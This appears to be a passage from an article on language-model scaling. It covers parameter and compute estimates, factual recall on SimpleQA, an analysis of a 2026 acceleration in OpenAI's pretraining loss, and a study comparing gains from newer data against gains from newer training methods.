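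The sizes of both models are undisclosed, but neither can be anywhere near 10¹⁸ parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would fill a million terabytes. Training it by the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10³⁸ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, according to Kaplan in IT之家. By the same recipe, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a dense model with about 900 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model could have several times as many in total.

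The forecast by Kandpal and colleagues now looks far too pessimistic, although they used a different test from SimpleQA, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google can count the training documents behind each answer from GPT-4.5 or Gemini. The forecast was probably too low partly because it did not allow for how often facts would be repeated in larger training sets. BLOOM trained on only about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter in its largest version. A fact that comes up once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 366 times in that much text, but 15,000 times in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.

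A model can also be good at other tasks without recalling many facts. In the table Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 scored only 34.9 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, although it is much better at mathematics than GPT-4.5. A developer that expects its models to search the web has less reason to add parameters to store obscure facts.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's record of its own losses covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI had started building much larger models, because it gives dates and losses but no parameter counts. Raschka would like to see the same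 losses plotted against training compute, which would help, although compute depends on the amount of data as well as model size.

Under the corrected scaling law, training Chinchilla on 14 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion would lower its loss by 0.043 nats at the same size. Getting the same improvement from size alone would take about eight and a half times as many parameters. Better data or a better design can also change the constants in the scaling law, so that a model with the same number of parameters and training tokens has a lower loss.

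OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a fuller explanation, in which OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had been idle. Larger models may well have been part of that, but gw presents this as the most ordinary explanation and doesn't claim it is established.

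The loss figure depends on the test text too. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, so training on a higher proportion of code could lower the figure for a model of any size. Code is also a poor test of tail knowledge, since a program rarely depends on who won an obscure prize. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's, despite its much better recall. Zvi also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts this himself.

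Patel and Han tried to measure how much such improvements help in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text. Newer data let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute, and newer methods with a little over a quarter. The two gains were mostly independent.

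Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a compute-optimal model with only about 290 million parameters. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, because a small model has little capacity and poor text would waste it, while a large one has room for almost anything that might be useful.
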